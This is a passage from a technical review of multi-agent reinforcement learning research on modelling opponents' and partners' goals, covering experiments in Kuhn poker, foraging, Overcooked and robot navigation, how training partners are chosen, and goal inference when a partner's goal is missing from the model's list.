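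For predator-prey and foraging, the researchers trained opponents with no diversity bonus, a low one or a high one. The bonus, adapted from a method by Zhao and colleagues, rewarded each new opponent for acting differently from earlier ones. The table shows which agents did best.

| Game | Against training opponents | Against unseen opponents | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | MIX and LIAM | MIX and LIAM | 10 |
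| Predator-prey, all diversity levels | MIX | MIX level with the others or ahead | 5 with training opponents, 10 with unseen ones |
| Foraging, no diversity bonus | MIX and OMG | OMG slightly ahead of MIX | 5 |
| Foraging, low bonus | MIX and OMG | MIX level with the others or ahead | 5 |
| Foraging, high bonus | MIX | MIX level with the others or ahead | 5 |
| Football | MIX | Not tested | 20 |

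OMG had the most uneven results. It matched MIX in two of the foraging settings, but in predator-prey with no diversity bonus, it did worse than the agent with no model. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting the whole future state when much of the current one is hidden. OMG's inference also normally uses the full state, as Petran and Edelkamp note, but here the researchers had to restrict it to what the prey could see. But hidden information can't be the only problem, because OMG also did poorly in football, where the ego agent could see everything.

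The gaps between methods generally widened as the opponents became more diverse. We would expect this if the models help by telling opponents apart, since that matters more when different opponents call for different responses. But the bonus made opponents act differently without giving them different goals.

A second experiment compared the targets more cleanly, because it used the same policy network throughout and gave it one of MIX's four embeddings at a time. Future reward was the best single target in predator-prey and foraging but did badly in Kuhn poker. The opponent's observation and the future state did well in Kuhn poker, where the opponent's observation includes its hidden card. Predicting actions was generally weak but highly competitive in football. Each of the four targets did poorly in at least one game. MIX matched the best of them in predator-prey, beat them all in foraging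 and football, and came slightly behind the observation predictor in Kuhn poker.

The extra encoders add little training time. In predator-prey, MIX took 4.3 hours to train, compared with 3.2 for the agent with no model, 3.4 for LIAM, 8.5 for OMG and 25.6 for MeLIBA. A designer who does not know which prediction target suits a game can therefore use several, as long as the opponents' observations and actions are available in training.

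### How reliable the results for unseen opponents are

The results for unseen opponents matter most for robustness, but they are also the noisiest. All methods scored lower against these opponents, and the researchers report the results as learning curves with a band of one standard deviation across training runs. If two methods vary equally, the difference between them must be about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level with five runs per method, or about 0.9 with ten. OMG's slight lead in foraging is therefore weak evidence that its target is better there, and the same applies wherever MIX was only slightly ahead.

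The choice of opponents is another source of uncertainty, which more training runs would not remove. Repeating the training shows how much an ego agent's score varies by chance, but if every run uses the same opponents, it does not show how the methods would rank against different ones. The unseen opponents were also not very unusual. In Kuhn poker, the researchers divided the opponents' possible strategies into six regions, so that the same counter-strategy wins throughout each region, and drew one unseen opponent from each. An ego agent that had learned the six counter-strategies would only have to choose the right one.

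The tuning may also have affected the margins between methods. The researchers tuned the shared policy settings using the agent with no model, and the settings common to all the opponent models using LIAM. They tuned each method's own settings separately. They acknowledge that tuning the policy for each method could change the margins.

### Memory without a model

The agent with no model chose each action from its current observation alone, while MIX and the competing methods could also use the history of the episode. In Kuhn poker, the agent with no model could see the opponent's card from the previous hand, but it could not track how often the opponent had bluffed over the last twenty hands. When a predictor beats this agent, the gain may therefore come from memory rather than from modelling the opponent.

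Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues partly address this with an agent whose single recurrent encoder was trained on all four targets. It scored lower than MIX in foraging and football. In a version of predator-prey where the prey could see every predator, it did no better than the agent without memory. So adding a recurrent network does not by itself produce MIX's results. But this encoder, like those in MIX, learned only from prediction errors. The study did not test an agent whose memory learned from reward alone, as supporters of implicit models recommend.

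The earlier studies did compare their methods with a recurrent agent that had no explicit model of the other agent. LIAM scored higher than this agent in all three of Papoudakis and colleagues' games, and came closer to the scores of a version that could see the other agent's observations and actions during play. Zintgraf and colleagues tested MeLIBA in a treasure hunt, where one partner collected only coins of one colour, another only coins of a second colour, and a third alternated between them. The ego agent did best by collecting whatever its partner left. MeLIBA scored 10.1, a recurrent agent trained on reward alone scored 7.7, and an agent that could not adapt to its partner scored 1.3. Memory trained on reward alone thus provided nearly three-quarters of MeLIBA's advantage over the agent that could not adapt. In the game of chicken, it provided all of the advantage, because MeLIBA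 and the recurrent agent both learned the best possible play.

These results suggest that in some games, learning to predict the other agent helps beyond what memory alone provides, though by less than a comparison with a memoryless agent would indicate. Both studies tested the ego agent only with the kinds of partner it had trained with, so neither shows whether the extra benefit carries over to new kinds. Testing this would require an experiment that includes both unseen partners and a comparison agent with equivalent memory.

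### Identifying an opponent without knowing its goal

An embedding trained on the ego agent's own reward might not contain any information about the opponent, so Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current opponent from the embedding. They used 1,600 episodes for training and another 400 for testing. In all three games they checked, the classifier was more accurate than both chance and a classifier that used an untrained encoder.

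But recognising an opponent is different from knowing what it wants. The fast and slow cooks, for example, worked at different speeds but all wanted to make soup. The label is also of limited use with a new partner that isn't one of the training policies. Papoudakis and colleagues tested an agent that predicted which of ten training policies it was facing. It nearly matched LIAM in the game with hidden colours, where the partners used clearly different messages, but did worse in the other two games. With 100 partners in the hidden-colours game, the agent fell much further behind LIAM.

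An embedding trained to predict reward can also miss a goal that matters. In the earlier two-pot example, the ego agent gets 6 for the safe action whichever pot its partner is heading for, and 10 for helping at the right pot. If the ego agent always takes the safe action, its reward can be predicted without knowing the partner's goal. Knowing the goal helps predict reward only when the ego agent tries helping at one of the pots, which sometimes earns 10 and sometimes 0. If the model were trained to predict the partner's steps instead, distinguishing the two goals would help from the start.

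### The case in which goals should win

Defenders of goal models can reply that the comparison did not isolate partners that pursue a familiar goal with a new strategy. The argument for goal models depends on this case, where predicting goals should work better than predicting actions. If a partner's goal and strategy are both familiar, a model of actions should work about as well as a model of goals. If both are new, neither model has learned much that applies.

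In Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues' study, the opponents in each game had the same overall goal, such as winning chips or catching the prey, so there was no overall goal to infer. Their short-term goals varied, for example which piece of food to collect next, but the study did not train a predictor on these goals or vary them separately from strategy. In the treasure hunt, partners did have different goals, and MeLIBA could tell them apart by predicting actions, but each goal came with the same strategy in training and testing.

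Two experiments by Yu and colleagues come closer. In the first, an agent and an opponent raced to one of two squares on an 11-by-11 grid. They gave one version of the agent the opponent's true destination and another version the opponent's true next action. The version that knew the destination learned faster because it had fewer combinations to learn about, but the two were equally effective after long training. This supports using goals to speed up learning, but the experiment didn't test robustness to new strategies.

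The second experiment used three StarCraft battles, in which the ego agent joined teammates it had not trained with. These teammates had the same goal as its training partners, to win, but came from separate training runs and sometimes from different algorithms. The version of OMG that picks the best upcoming state won more often than LIAM and a simpler action predictor, as one would expect if different strategies pass through the same subgoals. But the version that picks the worst upcoming state did no better than an agent with no model, so predicting future states was not enough.

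Yu and colleagues also checked how often the opponent's later path in a foraging game passed through the predicted state. The rate rose during training but peaked at about 16%. Requiring an exact match is strict, and the ego agent's response to a prediction can change what the opponent does next. Still, the low rate means the agent's higher scores may not come from correctly inferring its opponent's goals during play.

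## Does the benefit come from reading goals during play or from better training?

An agent with a goal model can outscore one without it even if reading goals contributes nothing during play. Adding the model may make training more reliable, giving the agent a better policy that would keep its advantage with the model switched off. Some designers also use a goal model only to choose training partners, so the ego agent never receives a goal estimate. The source of the benefit matters for robustness because a benefit from reading goals lasts only while the estimates are right about unfamiliar agents. If the benefit comes from better training, designers may be able to achieve it in simpler ways.

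### A foraging experiment

Petran and Edelkamp studied when a goal model helps, using their game in which two agents race for food on an 11-by-11 grid. The dense map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the sparse map has seven spread out behind walls. Agents see either two squares around them ("thick fog") or five ("thin fog"). The maps are symmetrical, so two equally good players would each collect half the food, which is 2.5 pieces on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

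The goal model is a transformer, a network that processes sequences. It reads up to 50 of the ego agent's past observations and predicts where the opponent is heading. To create the correct answers for training, a program goes back over each finished game and labels every step with the next piece of food the opponent reached, or with the opponent's final position if it reached no more. The program also blurs each label, so that a prediction one square off is penalized less than one on the far side of the grid. The opponent's true position is needed only for labelling, so the trained model can make predictions without it.

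Petran and Edelkamp trained the goal model before the policy, on games between scripted players. They had found that when the two began learning at the same time, the goal model's early predictions were noise. The policy network learned to ignore the model's predictions and did not start using them later.

The policy comes from a network that estimates the return $Q(o,a)$ from taking action $a$ after observation $o$. Leaving out some refinements, training moves each estimate towards the target

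$$y_t=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}+\gamma^{n}\max_{a}Q(o_{t+n},a)$$

With $n=1$, the target contains one real reward plus the network's estimate of all later rewards. Food is rare, so most of the real rewards are zero and the network learns largely from its own estimates, which makes training unstable. With $n=3$, the target contains three real rewards, and the reward for finding food affects the value estimates for earlier steps sooner. The researchers trained each agent three times with each setting.

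All agents trained against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food it believes is still there unless it thinks the ego agent is closer to it. Two other opponents appeared only in the tests. One is a forager that picks a piece of food at random and pursues it until the food is gone. The other is a tracker that sees the whole map, goes to the food nearest the ego agent if it can get there first, and waits there to keep the ego agent away.

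The table shows how many more pieces of food the agent with the goal model collected on the sparse map than a baseline agent with the same policy network but no predictions. The columns marked "blanked" show the results when the researchers replaced the trained agent's prediction map with zeros.

| Opponent | Fog | Three-step lead | Three-step, blanked | One-step lead | One-step, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
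| Greedy forager (training opponent) | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy forager (training opponent) | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Random-choice forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Random-choice forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

With three-step training, the goal model gained 0.31 to 0.52 pieces against the forager that the ego agent had not met, although the lower gain varied across the three runs by as much as the gain itself. The goal model gained almost nothing against the tracker.

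### Why predicting the tracker did not help

Petran and Edelkamp explain the tracker result by what the ego agent already knows. Fog hides which piece of food a forager wants, so a good prediction gives the ego agent new information. The tracker's destination depends on the ego agent's own position, which the ego agent already knows. If it is standing two squares from one piece of food and nine from all the others, it doesn't need a model to work out where the tracker will go.

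This is plausible but incomplete, because the ego agent may still not know how close the tracker is. In thick fog, blanking the predictions left it nearly 0.4 pieces worse off against the tracker, which Petran and Edelkamp attribute to losing sight of the tracker's approach. The tracker was also the only opponent missing from the goal model's early training data, so the model may have predicted the tracker's movements badly. Either poor or redundant predictions would produce a lead close to zero.

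The tracker also doesn't play like an opponent trying only to collect as much food as possible, since it gives up about 2.2 pieces of its own food to take roughly one from the ego agent.

### Blanking the predictions

The blanking test splits the goal model's lead into two parts:

$$J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{base}}=\left(J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{blank}}\right)+\left(J_{\text{blank}}-J_{\text{base}}\right)$$

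$J_{\text{model}}$ is the agent's return with working predictions, $J_{\text{blank}}$ is its return with the predictions blanked, and $J_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's return. The difference $J_{\text{model}} - J_{\text{blank}}$ estimates how much the agent gained from reading goals during play. The rest of its gain over the baseline, $J_{\text{blank}} - J_{\text{base}}$, must have come from training.

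After three-step training, which worked well for both agents, blanking the predictions removed the entire lead in five of the six cases. Two of those five involve the tracker, where there was hardly any lead to remove, so the three cases with foragers are better evidence. The agent also relied on the predictions more when it could see less. Against the greedy forager, it got 1.10 fewer pieces with blanking in thick fog and 0.48 fewer in thin fog.

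The result was different with one-step training, where the baseline often failed to learn the game properly. In thin fog on the sparse map, it was collecting less than half of its fair share by the end of all three training runs. In thick fog, one run collapsed completely and is left out of the table. The agent with the goal model never collapsed, and it kept a lead in all six one-step cases after blanking. Against the greedy forager in thin fog, blanking removed a little under half of its lead of 1.50. On the dense map in thick fog, it led by about half a piece against every opponent, and blanking changed this by no more than 0.05, so almost all of the benefit there came from better training.

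But there are simpler ways to stabilise training than adding a goal model. Against the greedy forager in thin fog, the one-step baseline collected about 1.67 pieces on the sparse map. Adding the goal model raised this to 3.17, while switching to three-step targets, which requires changing one setting, raised it to about 3.09. Doing both gave 3.50. The goal model therefore added 0.41 pieces when used with three-step targets, compared with 1.50 when used with one-step targets.

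On the dense map, the model added little (at most 0.23 pieces of food) wherever the baseline trained successfully. An agent that loses a race for one piece there can quickly reach another, so it gains little from knowing which piece its opponent wants.

### What else could explain the foraging results

The goal model's map summarises up to 50 past observations, but the baseline had no access to them. Some of the goal model's advantage may therefore come from memory, as in the previous section's comparisons with memoryless agents. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiment whether training became steadier because the model inferred goals, or whether any well-organised summary of the past would have had the same effect.

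One of their checks suggests that simpler information can provide much of the same benefit. They gave both agents a map of where food and the opponent probably were, which started from the opening position and changed whenever the agent saw something. In thin fog on the sparse map, this cut the goal model's lead over the greedy forager from 0.96 pieces to 0.04, averaged over one-step and three-step training. More than half of the change came from the baseline improving from 68% of its fair share to 84%, and the rest came from the agent with the goal model getting worse. In thick fog, however, the goal model kept a lead of 0.60. Knowing where the opponent was last seen seems to substitute well for knowing its goal only when the sighting is recent.

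The blanking test also gives the policy network an input it never received in training, when the probabilities in the map always added up to 1. Some of the drop may come from this unfamiliar map of zeros rather than from the missing information. That would make reading goals during play look more valuable than it is and understate the benefit from training. It might also explain why blanked agents sometimes did worse than agents that never had a goal model.

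Finally, the goal model's early training games included the random-choice forager, but the policy's training did not. The gains of 0.31 and 0.52 therefore show that a policy can make good use of goal estimates against an opponent absent from its own training, but not that the goal model can infer the goals of a kind of opponent that was absent from the model's training.

### Agents with favourite landmarks

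Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) show in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* how training can determine whether agents need to read each other's goals. In their task, three agents must spread out over three landmarks, and the team loses reward when a landmark has no agent nearby or when agents collide. The researchers trained the agents with MADDPG, which M3DDPG extends. The agents had no goal model or memory, and each saw only its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and other agents.

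Matiisen and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict from one agent's network which landmark another agent would end up covering. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Using the network's first hidden layer, the classifier was right 50 to 70% of the time, and it beat guessing from the first step of the episode. It did worse with the raw observations, so they concluded that the network had made information about the others' goals more explicit. But the hidden layer's size may explain some of the difference, because it contains 128 numbers and the observation only 14. A linear classifier can often do better with more numbers to combine, even when they come from an untrained network.

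To test the agents with unfamiliar partners, the researchers paired each agent with two scripted ones that walked straight to fixed landmarks. The partners' goals were very obvious, and the trained agent only had to take the remaining landmark. The table shows how often the team covered all three landmarks in one training run. Other runs gave a similar pattern.

| Free landmark | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
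|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

The original team of three succeeded 48% of the time. During training, its members had developed favourite landmarks. Agent 3, for instance, covered landmark 3 in 99% of the team's successful episodes. When the only free landmark was one that an agent almost never covered, success fell to between 2% and 5%.

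The two results come from different agents, so they don't show that these agents knew their partners' goals but failed to act on them. When an agent has a fixed preference for one landmark, a classifier can predict its destination by naming that landmark every time. Matiisen and colleagues therefore measured decoding in agents that they had trained differently, by shuffling the order of the agents at the start of each episode, which meant that an agent couldn't count on a particular partner always taking a particular landmark.

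Shuffling also helped with the scripted partners, with whom the shuffled agents succeeded about as often as with one another. Training an ensemble of several policies for each position in the team improved the scores of trained teams but did not close the gap. This may be because policies for the same position can be biased towards the same landmark, though the study did not test this. A single network controlling all three agents did much worse than ordinarily trained agents when the agents played together, but better with the scripted partners.

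None of these remedies added a goal model. Shuffling removed a shortcut that had let each agent succeed while ignoring where the others were going. This fits the finding by Mon-Williams and colleagues that agents learn about their partners mainly when doing so affects their choices.

### Using goal predictions to choose partners

A goal model can also improve training without giving the ego agent any predictions. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, trained a group of Overcooked agents in self-play while a separate network, the observer, learned to predict what each of them would do. They scored each agent by how predictable it was:

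$$\sigma=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\tau}\left[\ln p(a'\mid\tau)+\ln p(g'\mid\tau)\right]$$

The sum runs over $M$ samples of play $\tau$, and $p$ is the probability the observer assigned to the agent's actual next action $a'$ and next goal $g'$. Scores closer to zero mean more predictable behaviour. If the observer assigns each correct action a probability of 0.9, the action term averages about −0.11. For an agent that chooses among six actions at random, the term would average about −1.79 at best.

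Nguyen and colleagues used the scores to build a pool of 36 training partners covering a range of predictability. Once the pool was full, each new partner replaced the oldest one in the most crowded band of scores. They reasoned that an agent trained only with predictable partners will form habits that suit those partners, while one trained only with random partners will learn to do everything itself.

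One pool uses only the action term, and another uses both terms. The table shows average rewards in two kitchens. The best rival in each row is the highest-scoring of four other methods of building a pool.

| Test partners | Kitchen | Best rival | Action term only | Action and goal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New self-play agents | Asymmetric Advantages | 278.5 | 293.6 | 298.8 |
| New self-play agents | Coordination Ring | 112.3 | 120.9 | 120.4 |
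| Model that imitates human play | Asymmetric Advantages | 254.6 | 260.9 | 276.8 |
| Model that imitates human play | Coordination Ring | 105.3 | 102.8 | 114.4 |

Goal predictions added 16 and 12 points with the model of human play but made little difference with self-play agents or three scripted partners. With the scripted partners, the two versions averaged 307 and 309. So predicting goals can help even when used only to select training partners, though the benefit seems to depend on whom the agent plays with later.

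Variety in predictability may not have caused the improvement. The selection rule also favours agents from later in training, so the pools contained fewer weak partners. The pool based on goal predictions had 5 weak partners out of 36, the one based only on actions had 7, and the Fictitious Co-Play pool had 12. The ego agent may have gained simply from more practice with competent partners. Some weak partners still seem useful, since an agent trained only with skilled partners did worse with random partners than Nguyen and colleagues' agents did.

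Partners that are unpredictable in different ways can also get the same score. A cook with an obvious goal but an erratic route could have the same $\sigma$ as one that moves smoothly towards a destination nobody can guess. These cases are very different under the argument for goal models.

### When more variety made coordination worse

If much of the benefit comes from better training partners, designers need to know what makes a partner useful. The usual answer is variety, which Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*) tested with *quality diversity*, a search method that looks for solutions that are both good and different from one another.

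The researchers sorted teams of Overcooked agents by the number of onions they picked up, dishes they picked up and ingredients they put in the pot. They divided each count into ten ranges, which gave an archive of 1,000 cells, and searched for the highest-scoring team for each cell. They then trained an ego agent with a recurrent memory on this population, and others on four existing populations. The table shows averages over six kitchens. Higher numbers mean more variety in the first two columns and a higher reward with unseen partners in the last.

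| Training population | Variety in sub-tasks | Variety in skill | Loss when partners swap | Score with unseen partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality diversity | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |
| Random rewards for different events | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Partners that follow different trajectories | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Entropy bonus | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |

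The new population had the most varied behaviour and produced the worst ego agent. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether a population teaches the ego agent to model its partners. They measured this by changing the partner halfway through an episode. If $J_{ii}$ is the average return when the ego agent plays the whole episode with training partner $i$, and $J_{ij}$ is the return when partner $j$ takes over from $i$ at half-time, the loss is

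$$\Delta_{ij}=J_{ii}-J_{ij}$$

An ego agent that has adjusted to partner $i$ should do worse when $j$ suddenly takes over, so a large average drop in performance suggests that it was modelling its partners. Across the populations, this drop correlated more strongly with scores with unseen partners than any measure of variety did. The rank correlation was 0.7 for the drop, 0.3 for variety in skill and −0.4 for variety in sub-tasks.

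This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only five populations, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The loss is also an ambiguous measure of partner modelling. An agent that modelled its partner well enough to notice the swap at once would lose very little, so it would look as though it had no model. A swap could also help an agent stuck with a partner that never served the soup, which might be why the loss was negative for the quality diversity population.

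The benchmark created its test partners by giving agents random rewards for events such as picking up a plate, and the best-performing population came from almost the same procedure. The ego agent trained with that population may have scored highest because the test partners resembled its training partners, which further complicates the comparison.

The quality diversity population also lacked variety in some respects. It had by far the least variety in skill, and Strouse and colleagues had found that including less skilled partners improved results a great deal. Its members all came from one trained agent, and the search changed only the last layer of its network. The experiment shows that filling an archive with agents that differ in their counts of onions and dishes is a poor way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't show that variety is harmful.

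Other studies found that training with more distinct partners helps. Teiletche and colleagues kept the training budget fixed and always used a pool of eight partners, repeating partners when they had fewer than eight distinct ones. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the ego agent's performance by 34%. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper, studied agents that learn to adapt within an episode. Increasing the number of training partners from 15 to 30 to 45 improved their play with new partners, with the total amount of training held fixed. Drawing all the training partners from one part of the range of behaviour made the agents less adaptable.

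Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They argue that a robust agent must be able to reproduce every policy in a *minimum coverage set*, the smallest set that contains a best response to every partner it could meet. Two partners that behave differently but have the same best response add only one policy to this set.

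Suppose, for example, that the two-pot kitchen has 70 shortest routes to each pot, as in the earlier open kitchen. A designer could build 140 partners that all move differently, but if their routes don't get in the ego agent's way, it needs only two responses, helping at pot A and helping at pot B. With 70 partners that all go to pot A, the agent would see plenty of variety but miss half of what it needs to learn. Two partners, one for each pot, would cover both responses, though the agent might still need to see more routes to recognise which pot a partner is heading for.

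When the best response depends only on the partner's goal, as in this game, choosing partners by best response amounts to choosing them by goal. The designers then build knowledge of goals into the training pool instead of the agent. Rahman and colleagues developed a method that trains partners while approximating the minimum coverage set. It produced more robust agents than earlier methods across a wider range of two-player games, because it searched for partners that required new responses instead of repeatedly finding redundant ones.

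### Specialist partners

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, add that each partner should also have a consistent way of playing. They used a version of Overcooked with several recipes and recorded which recipe $X$ each pair of partners completed. A population's diversity is the entropy of the recipes over all its pairs, $H(X)$. Its specialisation is the average entropy within each pair, with the sign reversed, so a pair that always makes the same recipe is fully specialised. Adding the two gives the mutual information between recipes and pairs:

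$$I(X;\rho)=H(X)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[H(X\mid\rho)\right]$$

Suppose there are four recipes and four pairs. If each pair always makes a different recipe from the others, the diversity is $\ln4\approx1.39$ and the entropy within each pair is zero, so the mutual information is 1.39. If every pair picks a recipe at random each time, the diversity and the entropy within each pair are both 1.39, so the mutual information is zero. Diversity can't distinguish these two cases, and neither can the entropy bonus used by Zhao and colleagues.

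Charakorn and colleagues found that unspecialised partners produced less robust ego agents. One possible reason is that a partner willing to make any recipe may help with whichever one the ego agent starts, so the ego agent can always make the same recipe. A specialised partner forces the ego agent to find out which recipe the partner is making, which in this game is the partner's goal.

One way to obtain specialists is to train partners to score well with their own teammate and badly with other partners' teammates. But such partners can learn to recognise a stranger and sabotage the game, for example by deliberately playing an unplayable card in Hanabi. No ego agent can work with a partner like that, however accurately it models the partner's goal. Charakorn and colleagues call these partners overfit and measure the problem by how often they fail even with an "oracle generalist", a reference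 agent meant to work with any cooperative partner.

To remedy this, Charakorn and colleagues train a new partner alongside each overfit one and reward the new partner for the team's success. To earn that reward, the new partner has to steer the old one into cooperating, so it learns the old partner's speciality without learning to sabotage. Adding a step in which the new partner imitates the old one helped preserve the variety of the original population. They report that ego agents trained with the new partners were more robust than those trained with the original partners.

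## What happens when a partner's goal or strategy lies outside the model?

Goal inference can fail with an unfamiliar partner if the partner's goal is missing from the ego agent's list, or if the partner pursues a listed goal in a way the ego agent does not expect.

Goal inference should help most when the partner uses a new strategy to pursue a goal on the model's list, because the estimate can stay correct as long as the strategy looks like a reasonable way of reaching that goal.

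If the partner's goal is not on the ego agent's list, the probabilities of the listed goals must still add up to 1, so the ego agent settles on whichever wrong goal fits best. This does not always do much harm. Petran and Edelkamp's foraging game included a tracker whose target was the ego agent itself. Against the tracker, the goal model's lead shrank to almost nothing but did not become a loss.

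A partner that changes its goal during the episode causes a different problem. Even if the new goal is on the list of candidate goals, the ego agent has already built up strong evidence for the old one. An opponent can also exploit the ego agent by choosing actions that manipulate its goal estimate, in which case a goal model may be worse than none.

### A partner with a third goal

In the earlier two-pot example, the ego agent assumes that its partner is heading for pot A on the left or pot B on the right, and that it steps towards its goal 88% of the time. Suppose the partner wants to wash dishes instead, which takes it left 70% of the time. After seven left steps and three right steps, the ego agent's odds on A are $e^{8}$, or nearly 3,000 to 1, a probability of 0.9997. It helps with A and earns nothing, whereas the safe action would have earned 6.

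The ego agent is this confident because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, as Albrecht and Stone warn. A partner that wanted B would almost never take seven left steps out of ten, so the agent strongly favours A.

One remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis that gives each step a probability of 0.5. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of A after the same ten steps is

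$$\frac{0.88^7\times0.12^3}{0.88^7\times0.12^3+0.12^7\times0.88^3+0.5^{10}}\approx0.42$$

This is below the 0.6 at which helping with A becomes worthwhile, so the ego agent takes the safe action. The ego agent is also slightly slower to help partners that do want A, because one left step now raises the probability of A only to 0.59. It has to wait for a second left step, which raises the probability to 0.75.

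The remedy is less reliable than it looks from this one run of steps. A partner that goes left 70% of the time will take at least eight left steps out of ten in 38% of episodes, and eight are enough to raise the probability of A to 0.84. Even so, after ten steps the ego agent is helping at a pot in 38% of episodes, down from 90% without the extra hypothesis. But if the partner went left more than about 72% of the time, its behaviour would fit A better than a coin flip, and watching for longer would make the ego agent more certain of the wrong goal.

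Recent research on goal recognition often omits this hypothesis. *WoRD* (2026), which infers a moving agent's destination from noisy measurements, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) both assume that the true goal belongs to a finite set known to the observer. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) lets the set change over time, but someone still has to supply each new set.

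Another option is to test each hypothesis on its own. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) tests whether a hypothesised behaviour could have produced the observed actions, without specifying an alternative. In the two-pot kitchen, a partner that wanted A would take three or more wrong steps out of ten about 11% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not yet reject A. If the pattern continued to six wrong steps out of twenty, the chance of at least that many would be 2.5%, and the test would reject A. This is slower than using the "none of these" hypothesis, but it doesn't require guessing how partners with unlisted goals behave.

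*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) also uses such a test, and analyses when an agent can complete its task even though its hypotheses are wrong. In the two-pot kitchen, for instance, confusing two goals does no harm if the partner needs the same help with either.

### Deciding how far to trust the model

The ego agent can also infer how much to trust its model. Designers usually fix $\beta$, the partner's assumed efficiency, in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot infer $\beta$ from a person's movements. If the movements fit no known goal well, low values of $\beta$ explain them best. The robot's predictions then spread out in all directions, so it gives the person more room.

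To test this, they recorded 16 people walking in three settings and replayed the walks to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. In one setting, each person walked to two places that the robot's model included as possible goals and then to a third that it did not. The researchers compared their robot with one that always relied heavily on its model ($\beta=10$) and one that hardly relied on it ($\beta=0.05$). All three kept a similar minimum distance from the person, but the robot that inferred $\beta$ generally arrived several seconds sooner. In another setting, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. Inferring $\beta$ made the flights both safer and faster there, and it did no harm when the model was right.

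This directly tests what happens when a goal is missing from the list, and the result is encouraging. But the walkers were recordings that could not react, and the robot only had to avoid them. Avoiding a stranger whose goal is unknown works well when the task is to cross a room, but it may fail when two cooks must work together to make soup.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to a robot arm that learns how a person wants it to move a cup. The robot considered three preferences: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a preference the robot did not consider, its belief spread almost evenly over all the preferences it did consider, at the lowest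 values of $\beta$. A robot in this position can ignore the demonstration or stop and ask what the person wants.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may still mistake a missing goal for slight noise, especially if its hypotheses can explain almost anything. In the two-pot example, suppose the ego agent considers three equally likely values of $\beta$ for each pot (0, 0.85 and 2). After seven left steps and three right steps, it gives A a probability of 0.79 and helps with A. Its best available explanation is a partner that wants A and steps towards it 70% of the time. But an efficient partner that wants to wash dishes can take exactly the same steps as a clumsy partner that wants A, so the ego agent needs other evidence, such as what the partner does when it reaches the pot.

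### Known goals and unfamiliar habits

The partner's goal may be on the list, but the assumption about how agents pursue it may be wrong. Suppose the partner wants pot A but always fetches a plate from a shelf on the right first. An ego agent that expects direct routes sees three steps to the right and gives B a probability of 0.998. The "none of these" hypothesis doesn't help much here, because the steps fit B very well.

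*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns how agents behave from recordings instead of assuming that they act efficiently. For each goal on the list, it trains a policy to imitate agents that were pursuing that goal, including any detours and bad habits. It then compares a new agent's actions with each policy's and picks the goal whose policy matches best. In the kitchen, recordings might show that partners heading for A start by stepping right 80% of the time, and partners heading for B 90%. Three right steps would then raise the probability of B only to 0.59, so the ego agent would stick with the safe action.

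In one grid-world test, two goals each had several equally short routes, and the demonstrator always took the same route to a given goal. GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20 to 40% of a route. A method that learns action values by reinforcement learning, and so assumes near-optimal behaviour, had an F1 score of only 0.3 to 0.5 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect).

The table shows F1 scores from two other tests in the same grid world. The demonstrator kept making needless turns in one test and took the shortest route in the other. "Copying" trains a policy directly on the recorded actions, while "adversarial imitation" trains a policy until a second network cannot reliably distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings.

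| Demonstrator | Possible goals | Share of route seen | Expects near-optimal behaviour | GRAIL, copying | GRAIL, adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest route | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Shortest route | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

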